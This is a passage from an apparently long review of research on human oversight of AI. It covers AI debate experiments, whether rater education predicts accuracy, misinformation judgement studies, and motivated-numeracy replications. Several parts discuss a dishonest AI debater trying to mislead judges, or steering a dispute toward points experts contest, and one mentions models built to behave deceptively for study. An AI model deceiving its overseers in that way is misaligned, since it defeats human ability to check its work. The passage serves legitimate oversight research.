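Some recent studies have tested other kinds of help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), two groups judged long answers written by GPT-4, and both could check the claims online. One group also received research guidance from GPT-4 on how to evaluate its claims. The study concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to judges who already have the output of a system they know is usually right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). An AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts in AI outputs, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Similarly, the Mechanical Turk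 workers of 2022 had gained from quotes but not from arguments.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with a recent model and no hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The 507 participants, recruited online, first chose the statement they believed. Those in the debate groups then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. About half the participants in each group began with a false general belief about the topic.

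Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group, a significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. The comparison is hard to interpret because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the final gap of nine points could easily be due to chance. The debate group's accuracy would also have risen towards 50% if debate had only confused people into guessing.

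The study also contains better evidence for debate. Two other groups read debates and later discussed the question. After reading but before discussing, one group's accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and the other's from 50% to 54%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own. If we convert the percentages to counts and combine all three groups, the judges gave 157 correct answers out of 324 (48%) before the debate and 190 (59%) after it. Debate probably helped, but the judges were still wrong about 41% of the time.

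Michael and colleagues' judges did far better, at 84%, and there are several possible reasons. They could question the debaters and ask for more rounds, while Carro and colleagues' participants read a short, finished debate. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges were also competitive debaters. Finally, they could settle some disputes with a genuine quote from the story, while the debates about science had no source text to quote.

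### A missing text is not the same as missing training

That last difference limits what the hidden-story experiments can show about expertise. The judges lacked the story but had every skill needed to understand it, so they could interpret the right paragraph once a debater quoted it. Michael and colleagues' human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so debate was very efficient at finding the paragraphs that mattered. A judge who lacks years of training may not understand the evidence even after seeing it. If a debater quotes an accurate sentence from a chemistry paper, the judge may not know whether it applies to the reaction in question, or may misread a technical term.

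The non-experts who took the GPQA test could search the whole web and still got most of the questions wrong, so access to the relevant text did not enable them to use it. Debate might help more than a search engine, since a debater can explain a term and answer questions about it. But the judge would depend on explanations from two debaters, one of whom is trying to mislead, and would have fewer ways to check which is right.

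Carro and colleagues' questions come closer to testing missing expertise, but many of them depend on facts that a layperson could easily look up, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a limited kind of expertise gap, and that debate might work differently when the debaters draw on a large body of scientific knowledge. Their judges also started with no opinion about the stories, unlike people judging claims about, say, COVID-19.

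*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed a more direct test in 2019. Two specialists would debate a question in their field that has an agreed answer, one of them would lie, and a layperson would judge. The debaters might be allowed to quote a sentence or a paragraph from Wikipedia so that the judge had something to check. The subject could be physics, law or cricket, as long as the judge knew nothing about it. Irving and Askell worried that specialists, who practise telling the truth about their subject, may be bad at lying about it, so the honest side could win because its opponent was incompetent. Current AI models could do the lying instead, and the GPQA questions could supply the subject matter. None of the human trials described here did this.

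### Does debate help only good judges?

Irving and Askell thought debate would amplify a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. It would improve the verdicts of judges who are biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias, and of judges who can check facts but don't know where to look. It would worsen the verdicts of judges who welcome anything that supports their existing beliefs, because debaters could win by telling them what they already believe. This reasoning underlies their *threshold model*, the guess that debate helps judges above some level of ability and misleads those below it.

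They called this only an intuition and gave two ways it could be wrong. There might be a very wide middle range in which debate neither clearly helps nor clearly harms. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many. They did not know which side of the threshold most people were on.

A proper test would use one set of questions to measure how well people judge, then compare their verdicts on other questions with and without debate. The judges would need to differ widely in skill. Their skill would have to be measured on separate questions because some people do badly on any one set through bad luck and would seem to improve on the next regardless of what help they received. None of the human studies above used this design, although some of their results are relevant to the model.

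In the single-turn experiment, people who did better with the story alone also tended to do better with arguments (correlation 0.43). This suggests that some judges are consistently better than others, but not that the better ones gain more from debate. The two-turn experiment used only the better half of its pilot judges, and arguments still did not help them.

Michael and colleagues' judges also differed widely in accuracy. Every judge in the top half was right in at least 90% of human debates, and the best two made no mistakes in their combined 36 debates. Overall accuracy was 84%, so the weaker half must have averaged at least 68% if both halves judged about the same number of debates. Without any arguments, they would have been right about 50% of the time, because they hadn't read the story. Debate therefore seems to have helped the weaker judges too, but nearly all of them were experienced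 debaters or researchers, and it could still fail to help people much less skilled than the weakest of them.

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, and these models vary much more in ability. The table shows how often six of them chose the correct statement before and after reading the debate.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
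| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma-3-4B's fall were statistically significant. Gemma is a very small model, and its large drop is what the threshold model predicts for a weak judge. Two other small models also became less accurate, though not significantly. But GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were within two points of one another before the debate and then moved in different directions. If there is a threshold, accuracy before the debate is a poor guide to where it lies. That may be because this accuracy mostly measures whether a model already knew the answer, while the threshold is about how well a judge evaluates arguments. Khan and colleagues found that more capable AI judges were better at recognising correct arguments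 from both weak and strong debaters. This is further evidence that ability matters, but it doesn't show that debate harms judges who have too little of it.

The skill gap between judge and debater may matter as much as the judge's own ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared several oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger, so a judge who can oversee current debaters might not be able to oversee the next generation.

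### When experts disagree about the parts

Debate is supposed to let a judge settle a dispute between two systems over a long argument by deciding whether a single step is sound, because each system can attack the weakest step in the other's case. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that this will work for some of the most important questions. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent the method.

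Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI systems do the research needed to show that the next, more capable AI system is safe. Some of that work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. Other parts have no clear criteria, and people's judgement about them is systematically flawed. For example, researchers might run an experiment on a small model that they built to behave deceptively, and someone then has to decide how well the result applies to a much larger model that nobody built to deceive. Oversight methods that break a task into parts assume that a person can judge each part correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect some parts to remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, so replacing a lay judge with an expert would not solve the problem.

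Combining judgments about the parts into an overall conclusion is also difficult. In an invented example, ten papers each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance is 20%. A judge could evaluate every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion by wrongly treating the errors as independent.

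Bowkis and colleagues concede that breaking up a task is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody yet knows how often this is true of safety research. Easier parts may also not be enough if a judge has to decide all of them. Someone who judges each of ten parts correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. Debate might avoid this accumulation of errors, because the judge has to decide only the part that the debaters dispute. But a dishonest debater would have good reason to steer the dispute towards a part on which experts disagree.

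To find out how serious the problem is, Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments much like sandwiching. Non-experts would use different oversight methods on tasks that only specialists can judge, and specialists would grade the results. They also suggest using research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ends, so that the answer is known but the model can't recall it.

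## Does more schooling, apart from subject knowledge, make a better rater?

DeepMind required its raters to have an undergraduate degree in any subject. This rule assumes that schooling, or something that comes with it, makes people better raters even on subjects they never studied. The debate experiments can't settle whether this is true, because they compared ways of helping a judge rather than judges with more and less schooling. Other studies have recorded raters' education, but most measured only whether ratings differed by education, not which raters were right.

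### Studies that recorded raters' education

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, selected 3,968 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or harmless. Each comment had labels from at least six raters with a high-school education or less and at least six with more. They then trained 20 classifiers (programs that predict the label) on each group's labels, using a different random selection of raters for each classifier.

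The table shows how well the classifiers predicted each group's labels on comments that were not used in training. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. It is high only when a classifier finds most of the attacks and raises few false alarms.

| Classifiers trained on labels from | F1 on less-schooled raters' labels | F1 on more-schooled raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with high school or less | 0.885 | 0.861 |
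| Raters with more than high school | 0.839 | 0.830 |

The less-schooled raters' labels produced better classifiers, even at predicting the more-schooled raters' labels. These classifiers caught more of the attacks and correctly passed about as many of the harmless comments. This doesn't show that less-schooled raters are more accurate, because the test labels were also raters' opinions. The less-schooled raters may have been more willing to call a comment an attack, so training on their labels would make a cautious classifier flag more comments. A difference in consistency is a less likely explanation, because agreement within the two groups was almost identical.

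The difference between the two sets of classifiers was highly significant (p = 0.00000014). But this is weak evidence that a new group of raters would differ in the same way, because Al Kuwatly and colleagues could have lowered the p-value further by training more classifiers on the same raters' labels.

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, built POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 responses across four tasks from 1,484 people who matched the American population in sex, age and race. For three of the tasks, they estimated how people with degrees differed from people with a high-school education, after adjusting for gender, race and age.

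| Task | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments, 1 to 5 | −0.015 (not significant) | +0.052 (not significant) |
| Politeness of work emails, 1 to 5 | −0.145 (p < 0.001) | −0.135 (p < 0.001) |
| Answering questions about a passage, F1 from 0 to 1 | +0.027 (not significant) | +0.060 (p = 0.001) |

Pei and Jurgens did not compare education groups on the fourth task, in which people rewrote emails to make them more polite. The rewriting raised the average politeness rating from 2.8 to 3.6, and the gap between education groups in the politeness ratings was less than a fifth of that increase.

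If graduates and other raters disagree about how polite an email sounds, neither group is wrong. Even when a question has a right answer, a difference in ratings doesn't show which group is more accurate. If graduates reject 30 of 100 chatbot answers and other raters reject 20, the graduates may have caught ten more errors or wrongly rejected ten more good answers.

Only the reading task had an answer key. People highlighted the answer to a question in a passage, or indicated that the passage did not contain one. Graduate-degree holders scored higher, but when Pei and Jurgens checked 50 responses that did not fully match the key, they found eight in which the worker was right and the key was wrong. Workers also tended to highlight more words than necessary, which lowers F1 even when they have found the answer. Some of the advantage of graduate-degree holders could therefore come from highlighting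 fewer extra words. Answering a question is also a different task from judging someone else's answer, although both require careful reading.

### Separating a group from the people in it

A few unusual people can make two groups of raters look different. Suppose that ten people each rate the same 50 outputs from 1 to 5. These invented figures are their average ratings:

| | Individual raters' averages | Group average |
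|---|---|---|
| No degree | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Degree | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 2.0 | 2.8 |

A simple analysis treats this as 250 independent ratings from each group. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, and the gap of 0.2 is significant. But the whole gap comes from one strict graduate, and the other four graduates average exactly 3.0. Comparing five people with five people gives a standard error of about 0.21, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

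A model with a random effect for each rater makes this correction. In its simplest form, the rating that rater i gives to output j is

rating = α + βxᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + e

Here α is the overall average, xᵢ is 1 if the rater has a degree and 0 otherwise, and β is the difference between the groups. The random effect uᵢ is how much higher or lower this rater scores outputs than others in the same group do, so the strict graduate gets a large negative uᵢ. Similarly, vⱼ is how much higher or lower this output is scored than other outputs, and e is whatever is left over. The model also estimates how much raters vary, and if they vary a lot, estimating β precisely takes many raters, not just many ratings.

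Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, used a more elaborate version of this model. Their 252 raters in the United States and India judged whether a chatbot's last reply was safe in 1,340 conversations, with 60 to 104 raters per conversation. The people talking to the chatbot had tried to provoke an unsafe reply. Education was largely unrelated to the ratings except among Indigenous raters, and that estimate is very uncertain because there were only ten of them. This is the most direct evidence on ratings of AI outputs, but it measures how readily people call a reply unsafe, not how often they are right.

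Pei and Jurgens's model had a term for each item but not for each rater, so it probably overstates how certain their results are. A rough correction multiplies the standard error of an education effect by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the leftover variation that comes from lasting differences between raters. Each person answered about ten reading questions. If ρ is 0.1, the graduates' advantage is still significant, but if ρ is 0.3, it narrowly stops being so. People rated about 50 emails each, so the correction is larger for politeness. With ρ at 0.3, the difference for college graduates remains significant, but the one for people with graduate degrees does not.

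In a pilot study in *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbots' emotional intelligence, three annotators made predictions about people who had taken part in seven conversations. Accuracy correlated most strongly with having the same level of education as the person (0.54). But this result depends on only three annotators, and one annotator can change such correlations a lot. The correlation between accuracy and being of the same gender fell from 0.78 to 0.40 when the third annotator was added. The education result also concerns similarity, so it wouldn't show that more schooling helps.

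### Telling true headlines from false ones

The best evidence from tasks with known correct answers comes from research on misinformation. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the original data from 31 American experiments in which people judged whether news headlines were true. The 11,561 participants made 256,337 judgements and were right 68% of the time. The experiments measured analytic thinking with the cognitive reflection test (CRT), a short set of problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

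Sultan and colleagues analyzed two things separately, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones (measured by d′) and the general readiness to call headlines true. Their model included a random effect for each participant. The table gives the estimated difference between people two standard deviations apart in education or analytic thinking, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Telling true from false | Readiness to say "true" |
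|---|---|---|
| Education | +0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Analytic thinking | +0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.19 (−0.26 to −0.12) |

Sultan and colleagues found almost no difference between more and less educated people in how well they told true headlines from false ones, contrary to their prediction that more educated people would do better. More educated people were slightly more likely to believe headlines in general. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were much better at telling true from false, and also more sceptical.

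The figures below use these estimates to approximate a typical participant's judgements. "Less" and "more" mean one standard deviation below and above average, and accuracy is calculated assuming that half of the headlines are true.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less education | 69% | 26% | 72% |
| More education | 74% | 28% | 73% |
| Less analytic thinking | 69% | 36% | 67% |
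| More analytic thinking | 74% | 19% | 77% |

More educated people and more analytic people each believe about five percentage points more of the true headlines than their less educated or less analytic counterparts. But more educated people also believe slightly more of the false ones, while more analytic people believe far fewer. A test with only true statements would therefore make education look as useful as analytic thinking, and one with only false statements would make it look slightly harmful. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, a survey of 4,733 people in five countries, also found that one standard deviation more education went with a susceptibility score only 0.04 points higher, when the average was 2.30. The difference was not significant within any of the countries.

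Sultan and colleagues put education and analytic thinking in the same model, so the estimate for education mostly compares people with similar CRT scores. If schooling improves analytic thinking, that benefit is counted in the estimate for analytic thinking instead. The result is therefore a poor guide to whether schools teach people to judge evidence. It is more useful to an organiser who can give raters a reasoning test, because it suggests that also knowing their education would add little.

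Education may also look weaker because it was measured more crudely. Sultan and colleagues had to reduce it to three levels (secondary, undergraduate and graduate) to combine the experiments. But CRT scores were missing for 31% of the data, and the researchers filled in the average. Poor measurement seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because even the top of the interval for education is only a quarter of the bottom of the interval for analytic thinking.

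Headlines are much shorter than most chatbot answers and rarely contain an argument. The practice in reading and research that a degree provides might help people more when they check long answers than when they judge headlines. Graduate-degree holders had a small advantage in POPQUORN's reading task, which is compatible with this idea, but no study here tested it on AI outputs with an answer key.

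### How many lay raters match a fact-checker?

Combining several raters' judgements can compensate for individual mistakes. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from a set of 207. Facebook's software had selected the set, partly for being likely to mislead. Half of the lay raters saw only the headline and opening sentences, and the other half also saw the publisher's web domain. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

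The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. Allen and colleagues averaged the ratings of groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and compared each average with the average of the three fact-checkers. For groups of eight lay raters who saw the publisher, the correlation was 0.58, which was not significantly below 0.62. Lay raters who didn't see the publisher needed groups of 12 to get that close. With 22 raters who saw the publisher, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the fact-checkers' 0.62.

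This comparison flatters the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is a steadier target than one fact-checker. If every pair of fact-checkers correlates at 0.62, a fourth one of the same quality would correlate with the average of the other three at

3 × 0.62 / √(3 + 6 × 0.62) ≈ 0.72

By this rough benchmark, 22 lay raters nearly matched one fact-checker, and they were much cheaper. Each rating took about 36 seconds, and Allen and colleagues put the cost of ten ratings at roughly $0.90 per article.

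The fact-checkers' ratings are also an imperfect standard for judging the crowd. All three fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. When they agreed, crowds of 26 who saw the publisher could classify articles as true or not true with 83% accuracy, compared with 74% when the fact-checkers disagreed. The fact-checkers' mistakes and their real differences of opinion both lower the crowd's measured accuracy.

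Allen and colleagues did not examine education in their main analysis. They compared crowds of 26 people with CRT scores above the median with crowds of 26 at or below it, and did the same for political knowledge. In both cases, the higher-scoring crowd agreed significantly more with the fact-checkers, but it did not do significantly better than an unselected crowd, because averaging already cancels many of the weaker raters' errors. Selection mattered more for small groups. Using only the higher-scoring half of the raters roughly halved the number needed to reach the fact-checkers' correlation of 0.62.

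### Why the effect of schooling is hard to measure

In many studies, most raters have similar schooling. About 66% of Allen and colleagues' lay raters had at least a bachelor's degree, as did nearly all the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey. In Homan and colleagues' study, raters with a college education outnumbered those with less by nearly four to one. Al Kuwatly and colleagues had data on seven levels of education but merged them into two because some levels had too few people. Researchers can't learn much from such studies about raters who left school early, or separate the effect of a doctorate from that of a year at college.

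Raters usually report their own education, and mistakes or exaggerations make a real difference between education levels look smaller. If half of the raters have a degree, and a random 10% of each group misreport whether they have one, the measured gap will be only 80% of the true one. The measured gap could be even smaller if a job requires a degree, since applicants then have a reason to claim one.

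More educated people also tend to be older and have higher incomes. In POPQUORN's reading task, people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.116 higher than those aged 18 to 25, almost twice the advantage of a graduate degree. Beck and colleagues found that raters aged 35 to 54 checked AI-extracted figures more accurately than those under 35. Few people in their early twenties have had time to finish a graduate degree, so if a study ignores age, its effect could look like an effect of education. Pei and Jurgens adjusted for age but not income, and they think their politeness result may reflect social status. Including a random effect for each rater helps show how confident to be that graduates differ from other people, but not whether their degrees are the reason.

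Where researchers recruit raters can matter more than the raters' education. In the misinformation data, people from Mechanical Turk had a d′ 0.60 higher than people from Lucid, another recruitment service. This difference is nearly as large as the one for analytic thinking and far larger than the one for education. Sultan and colleagues suggest that people on the two platforms may differ in attention or experience. Beck and colleagues recruited raters through a third service, Prolific. These raters had completed a median of 523 earlier tasks, so many of them had far more practice than an ordinary member of the public. If graduates and non-graduates came from different platforms, researchers could easily mistake the platform's effect for an effect of education.

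Finally, screening can hide a difference among applicants. Suppose half of graduates and 30% of other applicants are skilled raters, who judge 85% of outputs correctly, while everyone else judges 65% correctly. Graduates are then right 75% of the time and the others 71%. Now suppose a screening test admits 90% of skilled applicants and 10% of the rest. Among those who pass, graduates are right 83% of the time and the others about 81%, so the gap shrinks from four points to two. A researcher who studied only the people hired would underestimate how much education predicts skill among applicants. But the two-point gap is the relevant one for someone choosing among raters who have already passed.

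## Are educated people less biased, or more, when evidence touches their politics?

In the data that Sultan and colleagues pooled, schooling made almost no difference to how well people told true headlines from false ones. This average could hide opposite effects, with educated people judging neutral questions better than others do but political questions worse. If so, a company would need to choose evaluators differently for a chatbot's answers about gun control than for its answers about chemistry. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a decade, but most of their experiments measure numeracy rather than schooling, so they are only indirect evidence about education.

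### Two predictions about good reasoners

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) set out two rival explanations of political disagreement about facts. According to the first, which they call the science comprehension thesis, people disagree because they misunderstand the evidence, relying on quick impressions that tend to favour what they already feel. If so, careful reasoners should end up closer to the evidence and to one another.

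Kahan and colleagues prefer an explanation based on *identity-protective cognition*, which is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping a person's beliefs in line with those of their group. They argue that one voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so the voter loses nothing by being wrong. But a voter who holds an opinion that friends and colleagues despise can lose those people's trust, and perhaps even work. It therefore makes sense for the voter to reach the group's conclusion, regardless of the evidence.

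Everyone has this incentive, but good reasoners are better equipped to act on it because they can find flaws in unwelcome evidence and notice support for their side that others would miss. Kahan and colleagues therefore predict that the best reasoners will be the most divided, but only on the few questions where a person's answer has come to signal which group they belong to. Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and on questions like that, better reasoners should be right more often.

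### The skin cream and the handgun ban

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues tested these predictions by showing 1,111 American adults a table of invented results. For some participants, the results came from a trial of a new cream for skin rashes.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

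The participants did not see the last column. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. Users were more likely to get worse, since 223 of the 298 users improved, compared with 107 of the 128 non-users.

Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two common shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Some people compare 223 with 75, see that most cream users improved, and overlook the people who didn't use it. Others compare 223 with 107 and overlook that far more people used the cream than didn't. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) points out that the task requires comparing fractions, and that people have much more practice with whole numbers.

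Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the table favoured the cream. For two more versions, Kahan and colleagues replaced the patients with cities. Some cities had banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen or risen. Depending on the headings, the correct answer was that the ban was associated with either less crime or more crime. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

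The participants also took a nine-question numeracy test and averaged 3.7 correct answers. Across all versions of the table, 59% chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. Numeracy helped a great deal when the table was about skin cream. About three-quarters of the top tenth of scorers were right, and liberals and conservatives did equally well. But when the table was about handguns, only 57% of the top tenth were right.

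Partisans were more likely to interpret the handgun tables correctly when the correct answer suited their side. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model of all the responses to estimate this advantage at 25 percentage points for people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points for people who had answered seven correctly. The more numerate partisans were therefore more divided, as identity-protective cognition predicts.

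The next table shows where the difference came from. It gives, in percentage points, how much more likely a person with seven correct answers on the numeracy test was to read the handgun table correctly than a person with three.

| | Correct answer suited their politics | Correct answer went against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 | +11 |
| Conservative Republicans | +21 | +3 |

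Only the two larger advantages were statistically significant. Kahan and colleagues think numerate partisans began with the same shortcuts as everyone else, but kept working and found the correct answer only when the shortcut gave one they disliked. Less numerate partisans may have disliked such answers just as much, but they lacked the skill to find the mistake.

This pattern also counts against the simpler explanation that people ignored the numbers and gave the answer that favored their side. If they had, less numerate partisans would have done as well as more numerate ones whenever the correct answer suited them.

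Kahan and colleagues estimated that the partisan gap was 20 points larger among the more numerate, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 4 to 36 points. Only about a tenth of the participants, some 110 people, scored seven or higher, and they were spread over four versions of the table. The participants were also ordinary adults rather than judges or lawyers, whose training might teach them to set politics aside.

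Even if the estimate is right, it is not a reason to avoid numerate evaluators. The high scorers were at least as accurate as the low scorers in all four comparisons above, and about 17 points more accurate on average. They were more biased in the sense that their accuracy depended more on which side the correct answer favoured. A numerate team of evaluators from one party would probably make fewer mistakes than a less numerate team from the same party, but a larger share of its mistakes would favour the party.

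### Education and polarisation in surveys

Surveys had found a similar pattern before the experiment was published. For *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Kahan and several co-authors questioned about 1,500 Americans. People who knew more science and were more numerate disagreed more with one another about how dangerous climate change is. Higher scorers saw slightly more risk than lower scorers among people with egalitarian and communal values, but less among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism.

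In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) studied education itself, using the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans. More educated people were more divided along political or religious lines about stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution, and along political lines about climate change. The study found little division of either kind about nanotechnology or genetically modified food. This fits Kahan's view that only some scientific questions become tied to people's identities.

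These surveys do not show that education makes people reason in a more partisan way. Educated people tend to follow politics more closely, so they may know their party's positions better. Some people also choose a party because they already agree with it, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether the party or the belief came first.

Polarisation can also increase without anyone becoming less accurate. Suppose that among people without degrees, 60% of liberals and 50% of conservatives accept a true claim. If 90% of liberal graduates and 55% of conservative graduates accept it, the partisan gap grows from 10 points to 35, although both groups of graduates are right more often than their non-graduate counterparts. The 2012 climate survey is harder to explain this way, because in one camp, people with higher scores were further from the scientific consensus.

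Tasks with a known answer let researchers separate polarisation from accuracy. Sultan and colleagues' headline data give some support to both predictions. People who did well on the cognitive reflection test judged headlines more accurately, but they also had a stronger tendency to call a headline true when it suited their politics.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Reports of whether the handgun result "replicates" can be confusing because researchers use the term *motivated numeracy* in two ways. Sometimes it means only that partisans read a table better when the correct answer suits them. Other times it means that this partisan gap also grows with numeracy, as Kahan's prediction about good reasoners requires. Several studies have found the gap but have not found that it grows with numeracy.

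Kahan and Peters repeated their own experiment with 1,596 people and found the same pattern, according to Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. Nurse and Grant found it in 504 Australians who read tables about climate change. Ballarini and Sloman did not find it, but they tested only 55 people, in a study of a way to reduce bias.

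Kahan objected to calling that small study a failed replication. He told Ballarini and Sloman in an email that the claim was misleading because their sample was much smaller and varied less in numeracy and politics. The statistician Andrew Gelman later posted the email on his blog as *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018). *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, a post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, uses Ballarini and Sloman's paper as an example of how evaluating replications can go wrong.

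Kahan and Peters also answered in *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" Are Greatly Exaggerated*. According to *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), Kahan and Peters hold that a fair test needs a large sample that reflects the range of typical Americans, because small groups of easily recruited volunteers could miss the effect.

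Their point about sample size is statistically sound. To test whether numeracy widens the partisan gap, a researcher can split the participants into a more numerate half and a less numerate half and compare the partisan gap in each. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about twice that of the gap in the whole sample, so measuring the difference as precisely as the gap itself takes about four times as many people. A test with 55 participants was very unlikely to detect a difference even if one existed.

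Connor and colleagues' own study had a larger sample but was still a weak test. They planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money after 746, most of them British. Half of the tables were about skin cream, and the other half were about a stricter immigration policy meant to reduce radicalisation. People did better when the correct answer suited their values, and greater numeracy did not clearly widen that gap.

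Connor and colleagues' study had a small sample, and its numeracy test was too easy. Participants averaged 5.4 out of seven, so the test could not separate very numerate people from fairly numerate ones. Participants also spent about ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table. Connor and colleagues thought this research might have made the more numerate participants less partisan. But only 43% read the table correctly, about the same as in the original experiment, so the research can't have helped much.

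Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, asked 1,202 Mechanical Turk workers to interpret six tables. The correct answer favoured liberals on two tables and conservatives on two, and the other two were non-political. The political topics were gun control, Obamacare, welfare and climate change. Participants were more accurate when the correct answer favoured their side, and this gap was about the same at every level of numeracy. More numerate people were more accurate whichever side the answer favoured.

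Baker and colleagues accidentally chose numbers for which one of the two shortcuts always gave the correct answer. This makes their study a poor test of Kahan's explanation, in which numerate partisans work past a wrong answer only when they dislike it. But the partisan gap appeared even on the easiest tables, where a quick look was usually enough, so stopping too early, as Kahan proposes, can't fully explain why people got those wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that some participants saw the correct answer and rejected it.

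If people misread tables because mistakes have no consequences for them, paying them for correct answers should help. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) tested this in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*. In May 2021, they showed 3,050 Americans a table about whether cities that required masks had more or fewer COVID-19 cases. About two-thirds were told beforehand that they would earn $1 for a correct answer. The table below gives the estimated share of correct answers among people one standard deviation below and above average in numeracy.

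| | Correct answer went against their politics | Correct answer suited their politics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, less numerate | 41% | 45% | 4 points |
| No payment, more numerate | 34% | 49% | 15 points |
| Payment, less numerate | 40% | 39% | −1 point |
| Payment, more numerate | 40% | 49% | 9 points |

The payment did not make people more accurate overall. A dollar may have been too little, or people may have lacked the skill to do better even if they tried harder. The partisan gap was smaller with payment at both levels of numeracy, but Chung and colleagues could not show that payment narrowed it more at one level than at the other.

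This study's results are closer to Kahan's than you would expect from one that researchers have counted as a failed replication. The gap was larger among the more numerate in both conditions, by about 12 points without payment, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and by 10 points with payment, which was significant (p = 0.02). If the true difference is the same in both conditions, the combined estimate is about 11 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 18.

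That calculation is rough, and the corresponding terms in Chung and colleagues' planned regressions were not significant at the usual 5% level. Oddly, numeracy did not predict accuracy among unpaid participants. Kahan's explanation assumes that numerate people can solve the table when they want to, so this may have been the wrong group to test it on.

A partisan gap doesn't always appear. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tested 1,114 people with tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, and adjusting for education made no difference. Stagnaro and colleagues class the outcome of *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed, while other researchers have called it a failure to replicate.

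Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own study to meet Kahan and Peters's objection. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits a random sample of the American population instead of relying on volunteers. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each of the 2,355 participants saw one table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers as in 2013.

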